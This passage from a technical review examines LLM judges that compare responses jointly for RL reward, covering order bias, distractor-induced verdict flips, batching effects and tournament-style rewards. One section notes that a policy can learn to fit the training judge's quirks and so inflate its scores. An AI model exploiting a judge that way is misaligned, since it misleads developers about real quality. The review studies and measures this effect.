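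The main judge in that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on a benchmark of 500 prompts, but most of the errors averaged out, so the same models came top in every run. Errors can't average out this way when a developer uses a single verdict as the reward for a rollout.

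## Judges that read several responses at once

A pairwise or listwise LLM judge reads the competing responses in the same context window (the text that the model can use at one time), so it computes its verdict on each response from the text of all of them. This is deliberate, whereas other texts in a hardware batch change a score by accident.

### How rivals enter the score

A language model processes text from left to right, and at each token it can use everything that came before. In a pairwise prompt, it can therefore use the first response when it processes the second, and both when it produces the verdict.

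Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained a judge of this kind from Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompt asks for the letter A if the first response is better and B if the second is. To score a single response y, they pair it with a reference response written by a language model and run the judge in both orders:

score(y) = [P(A | y first, reference second) + P(B | reference first, y second)] / 2

The score is the average probability that y beats the reference. When GRAM compares two responses, each is the reference for the other. If the judge can only output A or B, the two scores add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. With more than two responses, GRAM picks one at random as the reference, gives it a score of 0.5 and scores the rest against it.

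The choice of reference matters even if the judge has no biases. Suppose its preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and two responses have underlying scores of 2 and 3. Against a reference at 0, GRAM would score them 0.88 and 0.95. Against a reference at 2.5, it would score them 0.38 and 0.62, which makes the gap between them more than three times as large.

GRAM's training loss is close to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Let Z_A and Z_B be the numbers that the judge computes for the two letters before converting them to probabilities. When A is the correct answer, Wang and colleagues show that the loss is

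loss = −log σ(Z_A − Z_B) + ε × (Z_A − Z_B)

where ε is a small constant that discourages overconfidence. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with Z_A and Z_B as the scores. But a pointwise reward model computes each of its two scores from one response, while GRAM computes both numbers from both responses. GRAM therefore makes a new comparison every time it runs, not only during training.

A listwise judge does the same with a longer list. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one in *AffectOmni* to train a model that answers questions about people's emotions in videos. For each question, GRPO samples four responses, and the judge reads them together. Its prompt tells it to compare them before giving each a score from 1 to 10, and to produce a differentiated ranking. The same response could therefore get a 6 in one group and an 8 in a weaker one.

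Listwise judging also takes only one call to judge eight responses, while scoring them separately takes eight calls and comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that sorting algorithms can't safely skip any of the pairs, because a judge's preferences may form cycles.

### Finer distinctions and fewer ties

Judges that score responses one at a time tend to reuse a few numbers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 different scores. Two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and with four candidates, at least two almost always shared the top score. The study then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs, both by scoring each response separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly, with ties allowed. The direct comparisons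 almost always produced a winner, and they recovered real differences in quality between responses with tied scores.

AffectOmni's judge had a similar problem. When it scored responses separately, over 73% of its scores fell between 9 and 10 on a common 10-point scale. Joint scoring raised the standard deviation within a group from 4.9% of the mean to 13.8%. The prompt had instructed the judge to spread out its scores, and the wider spread doesn't show that they were more accurate.

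Wang and colleagues also report that AffectOmni's accuracy on their benchmark rose from 69.78% to 71.89% with joint scoring. But the same two figures appear in their test of reward components, as the accuracy of a version with one of the two new rewards (69.78%) and of the full system with both (71.89%). The extra reward may therefore explain some or all of the gain.

Research on grading legal answers provides better evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a study in which attorneys ranked answers of different quality almost perfectly when they compared pairs, but barely recovered the order with rubric scores. A GPT-5.4 grader also matched the attorneys' rankings better when it compared pairs. On US law exams, however, a pairwise judge that used the rubric did no better than ordinary rubric grading.

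Pairwise judges may also generalise better. In the GRAM experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry scorer and a plain pairwise judge on the same preferences. The scorer was more accurate on new pairs from the same dataset (69.3% against 66.8%), but the judge was more accurate on unfamiliar pairs from RewardBench (80.0% against 74.1%). The judge also keeps the language model's original output layer, which the scorer replaces, so its advantage on RewardBench may not come from reading both responses together.

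Fewer ties are an improvement only if the responses differ in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for the two responses differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10. It still picked winners when it compared them directly, but when the separate scores were nearly equal, repeating the comparison often changed its choice.

### Order effects and swapping

A judge that reads two responses together can change its preference when their order is swapped, even though the order doesn't affect which is better. *AesRM* (2026) tested UniRM, a general pairwise reward model, on pairs of videos. Swapping the order reversed its preference for 29.9% of pairs on one benchmark and 10.4% on another.

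The direction of the bias depends on the judge. According to *Writing-Zero* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first response 60% of the time, while the study's own judge initially favoured the second. Reinforcement learning brought the rate at which that judge chose the first response close to 50%. Order could still have mattered, because a judge that always chose the first response on half the prompts and the second on the other half would also average 50%, and swapping the responses would reverse every verdict.

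The usual correction is to judge each pair in both orders. *Before the Action* (2026) converts five possible verdicts, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse", into numbers from 1 to 0 and averages the two results. When testing judges, *ConsistRM* (2026) counts a judgement as correct only if it holds in both orders, so a judge that guesses at random scores 25% instead of 50%.

Averaging over both orders removes a simple preference for one position, but it also shrinks the margin. Suppose a judge would prefer response A 73% of the time if order had no effect, which is a log-odds of 1, and being listed first adds 2 to a response's log-odds while being listed second subtracts 2. The judge then prefers A 95% of the time when A is first and 27% when A is second. The average is 61%, so A still wins, but by less than it would without the order effect. If the judge reports only the letter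 of its preferred response, it will usually pick whichever is first, and the two verdicts cancel to a tie. Swapping the order can therefore bring back the ties that pairwise judging was meant to avoid.

Swapping the order also doesn't correct a bias that favours the same response in both positions. For example, a judge that overrates confident writing will do so whether the confident response comes first or second.

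### Superficial features count for more side by side

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features influence a judge more when it sees two responses together. They tested three features, which they call distractors: assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), prolixity (dense, elaborate wording) and sycophancy (excessive politeness and agreement).

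Their main experiment used existing answers by six language models to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. Four judges, two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, first chose between pairs of answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to add one distractor. Its instructions were to change only the tone, keep all facts and figures, and leave errors uncorrected. The judges then compared each pair again, and the researchers counted a flip whenever the rewritten answer won.

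For pairwise judging, the researchers combined the judge's probabilities for A, B and a tie across both orders of the answers. For absolute scoring, the judge scored one answer at a time from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the seven possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. The table shows the average flip rates.

| Distractor added to the losing answer | Pairwise | Absolute |
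|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Prolixity | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Sycophancy | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones. All four had pairwise flip rates between 32% and 38% and absolute flip rates between 8% and 11%. The pairwise rates already include the correction for order, so swapping the responses did not prevent these flips.

A judge can have a low flip rate without being good, since one that gave every answer a 5 would never flip. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran further tests in which they knew the right verdict. They wrote 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that software could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. They asked the judges to consider only whether the responses followed these instructions.

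In one test, both responses followed all three instructions and only one contained a distractor, so the right verdict was a tie. With absolute scoring, the judges gave tied scores in 85–93% of cases. With pairwise judging, they declared a tie in only 2–7%, although the prompt offered that option and told them to ignore length. (Weighted averages would almost never match exactly, so the researchers presumably rounded the scores.)

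A coarse scale would also produce many ties, so the more informative test compared a response that followed all the instructions with one that broke some of them. Without distractors, both methods generally identified the better response. Making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy if that response broke one or two instructions, while absolute accuracy hardly changed. The absolute scores were therefore fine-grained enough to reflect real mistakes, yet less affected by tone than the pairwise judgments.

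The size of the effect on ordinary answers is less certain. The main experiment did not measure how often preferences flip when o3-mini rewords an answer without adding a distractor. The judges also gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning, and the study excluded GPT models.

An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), found that the better method depends on the test. It compared judges' verdicts with human preferences on MT-Bench and on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one response looks better but doesn't follow the instructions. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the human labels. The last column gives the results for PREPAIR, the remedy the study proposed.

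| Judge | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, pairwise | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, pairwise | Adversarial, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |

Pairwise judging was more accurate than separate scoring on the ordinary pairs and less accurate on the adversarial ones, where GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than random guessing. The stronger judges lost much less accuracy. Ties may explain part of the contrast, because the separate scores on MT-Bench came directly from a rating scale and could easily tie, while on the adversarial pairs the researchers used probability-weighted averages, which almost never tie.

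Jeong and colleagues also asked pairwise judges to list each response's strengths and weaknesses before deciding. In 64 of the 100 incorrect verdicts they examined, the judge accurately described the flaw in the worse response but still chose that response. Asking for an explanation didn't reliably improve accuracy.

PREPAIR has the judge analyse each response in a separate call, without seeing the other, and then gives it both analyses for a final pairwise decision. Jeong and colleagues report relative gains averaging 24.48% on the adversarial pairs. The average absolute gain is about 11 percentage points, or 9 using a higher baseline for Llama 3.1 that appears elsewhere in the paper. When the judge wrote the same kind of analysis with both responses in view, most of the gain disappeared for the weaker judges, while GPT-4o was equally accurate either way.

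PREPAIR remained more accurate than separate scoring for every judge on MT-Bench. The method reduces the influence of superficial contrasts, but its final verdict on one response still depends on the other.

### Tests that change only the rivals

The distractor experiments changed one of the two responses being judged. A more direct test of dependence keeps both fixed and changes a third. Tripathi and colleagues report such a test in an appendix, using Llama 3 judges and responses from UltraFeedback. A judge ranked responses A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B shown in the same order and positions. The table shows how often the judge's preference between A and B reversed.

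| Judge | Third response listed last | Third response listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The difference between the columns is consistent with left-to-right processing. When the third response comes last, the model processes A and B the same way in both prompts, and only the verdict can change. When it comes first, it can also affect how the model represents A and B. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the ranking changed when a judge received the same prompt twice, so some of these reversals could be noise.

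*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found attraction effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates rather than responses. The models were more likely to choose one candidate over another when a third, clearly worse than the first, was added. The commercial classifier that Rajput and colleagues studied showed no such effect, so the direction of the shift may depend on the model or the task.

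Rajput and colleagues also tested a small Qwen model that receives all the labels in its prompt, as an LLM judge would. Adding another label typically changed the model's odds between the original two by a factor of two to three, compared with 1–3% for the separate scorer Kev-4B.

Xie and Alanwar ran the most detailed test, using batches of unrelated items. Developers often put many items in one prompt to save money and ask for a verdict on each. Xie and Alanwar had five models, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, rate 2,000 social media comments for harm and grade 2,000 student answers. They divided the items into prompts of 25, then repeated the task with different random groupings.

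Grouping the items differently changed 11–22% of the decisions, while renaming their labels or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%. One correct student answer was graded "correct" with 97% probability alone, but "partial" with nearly 100% probability in one batch of 25. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, regrouping changed 6–15% of decisions. On an easier task, deciding whether a review was positive, regrouping changed only 3–4% of the five smaller models' decisions.

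The problem barely showed in overall accuracy, which Xie and Alanwar measured with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Batching changed AUROC by −0.033 to +0.010 for the smaller models.

The result shows that a language model may not keep its verdicts separate even when the task requires it. It doesn't show how much a judge's score for one rollout changes when the other rollouts change, because the items here were not competing with one another and the prompt did not ask for a comparison.

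### When earlier verdicts influence later ones

A judge that scores a list writes its verdicts one after another, so each verdict can depend on the earlier verdicts as well as on the other texts. Xie and Alanwar separated these influences by stopping a model just before it wrote a verdict and editing the preceding text. Replacing its earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the other texts changed 9–26%. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), adding a record of a previous evaluation to the prompt lowered the ratings that seven of eight models gave to a fixed set of texts.

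Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found an extreme form of this problem. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They wanted to train one without human labels, using an existing language model's judgement. They inserted a plus sign after each correct step and a minus sign after the first wrong one, then measured the probability the language model assigned to those signs. A plausible set of labels should get a high total log-probability.

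One method placed about 13 labelled solutions in one context and scored all the labels together, because a language model was expected to judge more reliably with several solutions in view. But the score could become very high when every solution had the same label, whether all were marked as fully correct or all as wrong from the first step, and regardless of the mistakes they contained. Identical labels made one another more probable, since a language model gives a plus sign a higher probability after a long run of plus signs.

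Gadetsky and colleagues fixed this with a penalty on these two extreme labels. Each solution has a weight that rises slowly with its length, and the penalty applies only when solutions with extreme labels make up more than 75% of the total weight:

penalty = max(0, weight of solutions with extreme labels − 0.75 × total weight)

With 12 solutions of equal length, the penalty is zero for up to nine extreme labels and grows with each additional one. It applies equally to a collapse and to a batch in which nearly every solution really is correct. Gadetsky and colleagues call it a weak safeguard, and changing the threshold made no significant difference to performance.

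The trained model found first errors better than the original language model did when it scored solutions one at a time. The F1 score, which combines accuracy on correct and flawed solutions, rose from 0.50 to 0.58 on school-level problems and from 0.29 to 0.43 on olympiad problems. Gadetsky and colleagues attribute the gains to joint scoring, but they compared a trained model with an untrained one, and a comparison with a model trained on separate scores would be fairer. They used joint scoring only for training, and the finished reward model scores each solution alone.

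### What shuffling and voting leave behind

A pair of responses has only two orders, so a judge can be given both, but four responses have 24 orders and eight have 40,320. With longer lists, developers can only shuffle the responses several times and combine the results. Shuffling can average out the effects of position and order, but not the effect of which responses are in the list, because every prompt still contains the same ones.

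Xie and Alanwar measured how much this helps by judging every batch of 25 in nine different orders and taking a majority vote. Moving an item to another batch still changed 52–60% as many decisions as it had without voting, even though voting required nine times as many judgements. Many of these changes remained because majority voting ignores how close each verdict was, so adding votes reduces the changes slowly. They calculate that 42–45% of the changes would remain after nine votes even if the other items in the batch had no lasting effect. When they include that effect, their model predicts that 4.5–8.9% of decisions would still differ between batches after any number of shuffles.

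Varying the neighbours as well removes this dependence on one particular batch, but after a majority vote over 15 random batches, 8.4–17.8% of decisions still differed from the verdicts that items got alone. More votes make the batched verdict more stable, but they don't remove a consistent shift caused by batching itself. Accuracy was similar in both conditions, so the single-item verdict isn't necessarily the right one.

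Averaging a judge's scores over every order of a group of four responses gives each response a stable score within that group, but replacing one response can still change the others' scores. Averaging over many different groups gives a score relative to the typical rival, much as a Borda score is relative to the candidate pool. If the judge overrates assertive writing next to plainer writing, both averages will include that error.

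Scoring each response in a separate call prevents the other responses from affecting its score, but it can also lose useful information. When Rajput and colleagues replaced a single choice among labels with a yes-or-no question about each label, adding labels hardly affected the scores. But choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate overall than the single choice, and nearly 16 points less accurate with 128 labels.

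## Turning comparisons among a policy's own samples into rewards

A judge that compares responses returns a winner or a ranking, but GRPO needs a numerical reward for each rollout. The rule that converts these results into rewards determines how many judge calls a training step needs and how much a rollout's reward depends on the other rollouts in its group.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the problem that leads developers to compare responses. They train agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning, which have no answer key. As the policy improves, its rollouts become more alike, which worsens the bunching of separate scores described in the previous section. When they repeatedly scored one example group, the judge's scores for a single rollout varied about as much as the scores of different rollouts, so noise could easily hide real differences in quality.

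### Win rates over all pairs

The most direct method compares every pair of rollouts in a group of K and rewards each one with its win rate:

reward of a rollout = number of siblings it beats / (K − 1)

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses this reward in place of a reward model. Zhang and colleagues use the resulting ranking as the standard for checking methods that need less computation.

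Suppose a policy writes four responses, X, P, Q and R. In the table below, a 1 means that the row's response beats the column's.

| | X | P | Q | R | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| P | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 0.33 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

Now suppose X and R appear in another group, alongside two better responses, S and T.

| | S | T | X | R | Reward |
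|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| T | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| X | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 0.33 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

X is the same text in both groups and beats R in both, but its reward falls from 1.00 to 0.33. Its GRPO advantage goes from +1.34 to −0.45, so training on the first group makes X more likely and training on the second makes it less likely. Siblings can also reverse the advantage of a response with a pointwise score, but that score stays the same and gives developers something fixed to track, which a win rate does not.

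A response's reward also depends on chance, because the other responses in its group are a random sample of the policy's output. In a group of eight, a response that would beat exactly half of the policy's output wins two or fewer of its seven comparisons 23% of the time, and five or more another 23% of the time. Larger groups reduce this variation but require more comparisons. A group of eight has 28 pairs, while a group of 16 has 120.

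### Cheaper ways to rank a group

A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shuffles eight rollouts and splits them into pairs. The judge picks a winner from each pair, and each winner gets a point and goes into the next round, until one rollout remains. This takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls. The overall winner gets three points, the other finalist two, the losing semi-finalists one each, and the four first-round losers none.

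The result of a single tournament depends heavily on the draw. Even with a perfectly reliable judge, the second-best rollout has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and getting no points, like the worst. Yang and colleagues therefore repeat the tournament with new shuffles and add up the points. They rescale the totals so that the lowest in the group is 0 and the highest is 1, then add a separate reward for following the required format. In a second design, the judge picks two winners from each set of four until two rollouts remain, which takes only three judge calls per tournament.

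Zhang and colleagues seed the knockout tournament so that ranks depend less on the random draw. They generate one of the eight rollouts without random sampling, and the judge compares each of the other seven with it. The results determine the seeding, which pairs the strongest rollout with the weakest in the first round and keeps strong rollouts from meeting early. A rollout's final rank depends on how far it advances. The seven seeding matches and seven knockout matches are each judged in both orders, which takes 28 calls. Zhang and colleagues report that this is nearly as accurate as comparing every pair.

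*RRC* (2026) proposes comparing rollouts with fixed references as well as comparing them within the group. With fixed references, a rollout's reward is its win rate against them, and the other rollouts in its group have no effect until GRPO normalises the rewards. But once the policy's responses beat every reference, they all get the maximum reward, so the rewards no longer show which responses are better.

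*RankBuffer* (2026) keeps a scale of earlier responses for each prompt, starting with four "anchors" ordered from worst to best. The judge reads all four together with one new rollout and decides where the rollout belongs, such as between the second and third anchors. If several rollouts fall in the same gap, the judge ranks them against one another in a separate call. The method then converts the group's complete order into evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1.

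The scale changes as the policy changes. A rollout that falls beyond either end of the scale can become the new anchor at that end. If three or more rollouts fall in the gap between two anchors, one of them becomes a new anchor. The method drops an interior anchor if no rollout falls next to it for three passes through the data.

Storing the anchor scale reduces the compute needed for ranking, but the reward still depends only on a rollout's rank within its group, so it is as relative as a win rate. If all eight rollouts are better than the top anchor, the worst of them still gets −1.

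| Method | Judge calls for eight rollouts |
|---|---|
| Scoring each rollout alone | 8 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 |
| Knockout in pairs, three repeats | 21 |
| Choosing two from four, eight repeats | 24 |
| Seeded knockout, both orders | 28 |
| Comparison with seven fixed references | 56 |
| Stored scale with four anchors | 9 to 12 |

Each call that uses the stored scale takes more tokens, because the judge has to read the anchors as well as the rollout. In *RankBuffer*'s main experiment, the method averaged 9.2 calls per group, close to the 7.8 for pointwise GRPO, but its judge processed 3.5 times as many tokens. A judge that compared all pairs processed 7.5 times as many.

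### Why the average win rate is always one half

Munos and colleagues define one policy's win rate against another as the average probability that a response from the first beats an independent response from the second. When a policy competes with itself, both responses, y and y′, come from the same distribution. Swapping their names changes nothing, so

average of P(y beats y′) = average of P(y′ beats y)

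For every pair of responses, P(y beats y′) + P(y′ beats y) = 1. When y and y′ are sampled independently from the same policy, the two probabilities have the same average, so each averages one half.

The rewards average 0.5 in every group in which the judge compares all pairs. A group of K responses has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair produces one win, worth 1/(K − 1), so the rewards add up to K/2. Both tables above have the same average, although the responses in the second are better, and an untrained policy gets the same average reward as an excellent one.

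The identity holds only if a tie counts as half a win for each response. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a tie counts as zero for both, so if 20% of comparisons are ties, the average reward is 0.40. A rising reward curve would then mean that the judge was declaring fewer ties.

Yang and colleagues warn that their reward curve can't show whether training has converged, because the set of responses being compared keeps changing. They use the curve only to check that the reward calculation is working, and they measure progress on an outside benchmark. The identity gives a more basic reason for the warning, because each pairwise knockout awards seven points in total however good the rollouts are.

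Rescaling the points allows the average reward to change, but not in a helpful way. Suppose the judge runs two tournaments and at least one rollout gets no points. If the same rollout wins both, its total is six, and the average rescaled reward is (14/8)/6 = 0.29. If the highest total is only three, the average doubles to (14/8)/3 = 0.58 because the results of the two tournaments differ more.

Yang and colleagues' training logs contain an example of this kind of disagreement. After two tournaments, the top rollout had only three points. Since the winner of each tournament gets three points, two different rollouts must have won, and each must have lost in the first round of the other tournament. A judge with one consistent ranking would have picked the same winner both times, however the rollouts were paired, so this judge's verdicts must have changed with the order of presentation or formed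 a cycle.

### Results with tournament rewards

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write long research answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers using criteria that GPT-4o had written for each question. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks, after one and two passes through the training data. The untrained policy scored 32.13.

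| Reward | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise GRPO, one overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Pointwise GRPO, a score for each criterion | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best tournament design | 52.28 | 55.09 |

Tournaments clearly beat pointwise GRPO, which in one version lost all its gains during the second pass. But GDPO, another pointwise method, slightly outperformed all-pairs comparison by the second pass. It normalises the scores for each criterion separately before combining them. Better processing of pointwise scores can therefore improve results as much as comparing all pairs does. The abstract reports that tournaments gained 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, which is their lead over all-pairs comparison. Their lead over GDPO is 4.38 points.

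The results also varied erratically with the number of repeats.

| Repeats | Pairs, first pass | Pairs, second pass | Fours, first pass | Fours, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

Three repeats of the paired design gave the best result after the first pass but the worst of the five after the second, even though more repeats reduce the effect of chance and so should improve the ranking or at least do no harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that sharp comparisons suit early training, when rollouts differ widely, and that larger sets suit later training. That doesn't explain why three repeats did much worse than both two and four. Each figure comes from a single training run, so ordinary variation between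 runs may be responsible.

This variation makes the headline result less certain, because that result compares the best of ten tournament runs with one run of each alternative. The ten second-pass scores average 51.8, only about a point above GDPO and all-pairs comparison, and four of the ten are below both.

Tournaments are also much slower than pointwise scoring. The first pass took 68 hours with three paired tournaments per group, 89 hours with all pairs, and an average of about 11 hours with pointwise rewards.

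### Results with a stored scale

*RankBuffer* compares more of these methods in one experiment. The policy was Qwen3-8B, the judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and training made four passes over 1,000 prompts. The initial anchors came from Nectar, a public dataset with seven ranked responses to each prompt.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise GRPO | 72.73 | 53.06 |
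| Best pointwise method (DAPO, a GRPO variant) | 74.22 | 53.44 |
| Seven fixed references | 71.74 | 51.61 |
| Knockout in pairs, three repeats | 80.75 | 56.82 |
| Seeded knockout | 82.24 | 57.47 |
| All pairs, ranked by win rate | 81.80 | 56.38 |
| All pairs, as in *RRC* | 82.92 | 57.71 |
| Stored scale | 82.80 | 57.27 |

Every method that ranked rollouts within the group beat every pointwise method. The stored scale scored 10 points higher than pointwise GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.9 to 2.7 points higher on the other three benchmarks. The differences among the ranking methods are too small to interpret, since the two versions of all-pairs comparison differ by 1.3 points.

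Most of the stored scale's gain over pointwise GRPO depended on the extra calls used to rank rollouts that fell in the same gap. When those rollouts shared a rank instead, the average fell from 57.27 to 54.34.

Fixed references did worse than pointwise GRPO, perhaps because the policy's responses became better than the references. With the stored scale, responses that had extended its upper end made up 82% of the top tenth of anchors by the end of training, so many rollouts were better than the best Nectar response. Fixed references would give most such rollouts the same high reward. This isn't a direct test of *RRC*, which takes its references from a language model instead of Nectar. In *RRC*'s own experiments, ranking-based rewards raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8% to 41.3%.

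Updating the scale, which should help if the policy outgrows its anchors, had mixed results. With initial anchors from Nectar, freezing the scale after the first pass lowered the average from 57.27 to 55.01. With initial anchors from the policy's own rollouts, freezing it raised the average from 55.34 to 56.54. The policy's own responses may have started close enough to its later level to need no updating, or the difference may be chance. The number of initial anchors had no consistent effect either. Four anchors did better than two or seven when they came from Nectar, but worse when they came from the policy.

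### When the same judge rewards and grades

In both main experiments, the judge that supplied the rewards also graded the final results. A policy that learns to match the judge's particular preferences will score well even if its answers are no better. The pointwise methods used the same judge, so their scores could be inflated in the same way. But a reward that separates rollouts more sharply may also train the policy to match those preferences more effectively.

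*RankBuffer*'s appendices contain no results from another judge. Yang and colleagues do regrade their first-pass policies, using Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

| Reward | Training judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 32.13 | 14.12 |
| Pointwise GRPO, a score for each criterion | 42.79 | 24.22 |
| GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 35.50 |

The four tournament policies scored between 38.64 and 43.06 with the new judge, all above the alternatives, so their advantage doesn't come only from fitting the original judge. Pointwise GRPO with separate criteria had the best pointwise score with the original judge but the lowest score of any trained policy with the new one, so a grade from the training judge can be badly misleading.

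Yang and colleagues regraded only the policies from the first pass, not those that produced the headline score of 55.09. Both judges are also Qwen models and may share some preferences. Grading the policies three times gave almost identical scores, which shows that the judge is consistent but doesn't measure how much scores vary between training runs.

On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, first-pass policies trained with tournament rewards scored 51.05 to 52.54, compared with 51.69 for all-pairs comparison and 48.21 to 50.55 for the pointwise methods. Comparison still did better than pointwise scoring, but by a smaller margin, and only one of the four tournament settings beat comparing all pairs.

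### When preferences form a cycle

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can represent these preferences. A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, as Swamy and colleagues point out for a similar case.

If response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, comparing every pair gives all three equal rewards. In a knockout tournament, the winner depends on the draw. For example, if a fourth response, W, loses to all three, whichever response meets W in the first round wins the tournament. When A meets W, B beats C in the other match and then loses to A in the final. Repeating the tournament with different draws averages out this effect.

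Cycles can occur even if every person is consistent, as with the annotators in Procaccia and colleagues' clone example. Munos and colleagues give a simpler case with three groups of people. The first prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B, and each group is otherwise indifferent. If the groups are the same size, people choose B over A two thirds of the time, and likewise A over C and C over B.

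It is less clear how often LLM judges produce true cycles. The tests of latent orderings described earlier found that language models' preferences break a stricter consistency rule, but preferences can break that rule without forming a cycle. Random errors also produce cycles. A judge that chose by coin toss would, on average, produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three responses, or 14 of the 56 sets in a group of eight. To tell a true cycle from random error, researchers would have to repeat each comparison in both orders and check that the same cycle came back. The all-pairs runs in *RankBuffer* include about 100,000 comparisons each, but the paper doesn't report how many cycles they contain.

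### Policies that no rival beats on average

When preferences form a cycle, every individual response loses to another. A policy can still mix its responses so that no rival policy beats it more than half the time. This mix is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the judge's preference. Munos and colleagues call the approach Nash learning, while Swamy and colleagues call the mix a minimax winner, a term from voting theory. No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because a rival could copy it, and by the identity above, a policy wins half its comparisons with a copy of itself.

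In the example with three equal groups, the equilibrium is to produce A, B and C a third of the time each. If the first group shrinks to 30% of people and the others grow to 35% each, the equilibrium becomes 35% A, 35% B and 30% C, whereas a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward would produce only A. If the first group instead became slightly larger than the others, that policy would produce only B. The equilibrium shifts much more smoothly when the population changes slightly, although any response it produces will still lose to one of the others about two thirds of the time.

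Rewarding responses by their win rate against the policy's other responses to the same prompt is a form of self-play, since the opponent is always the current policy. If preferences are cyclic, this can make training go in circles. Suppose B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. When the policy mostly writes A, B has the highest win rate, so training shifts the policy towards B. C then has the highest win rate, so training shifts towards C, and then back to A.

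Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the minimax winner. The proof requires a learning algorithm with "no regret", meaning that in the long run it does nearly as well as the best fixed policy would have done. The proof doesn't guarantee that the last policy, which developers would normally use, is close to the minimax winner. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, self-play consistently found the minimax winner when preferences were cyclic, while reward-model training always settled on a single behaviour.

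Munos and colleagues avoid averaging the policies from successive training steps by changing the opponent to a blend of the current policy and the starting model. They prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game that penalises drift from the starting model. The proof covers policies that can set the probability of each response separately, which a neural network can't do.

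They also tested the method on summarisation, using PaLM 2 Large to compare the summaries. A policy trained against a blend with a small share of the starting model beat the self-play policy in 59.2% of comparisons and a policy trained only against the starting model in 83.7%.

The policy trained only against the starting model was the worst of the trained policies at beating it. It won 94.3% of those comparisons, and it lost to every other trained policy. This may be because a policy that already wins 94% of its comparisons has little reward left to gain, as happens when a policy has become much better than a fixed reference. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all the Nash methods without tuning each one, so a better-tuned version might do better. They also say that the experiment isn't a fair test of Nash learning against ordinary RLHF.

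### Training a pointwise scorer through comparisons

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to train a reward model that can score each rollout separately during policy training. The reward model is a language model that reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score.

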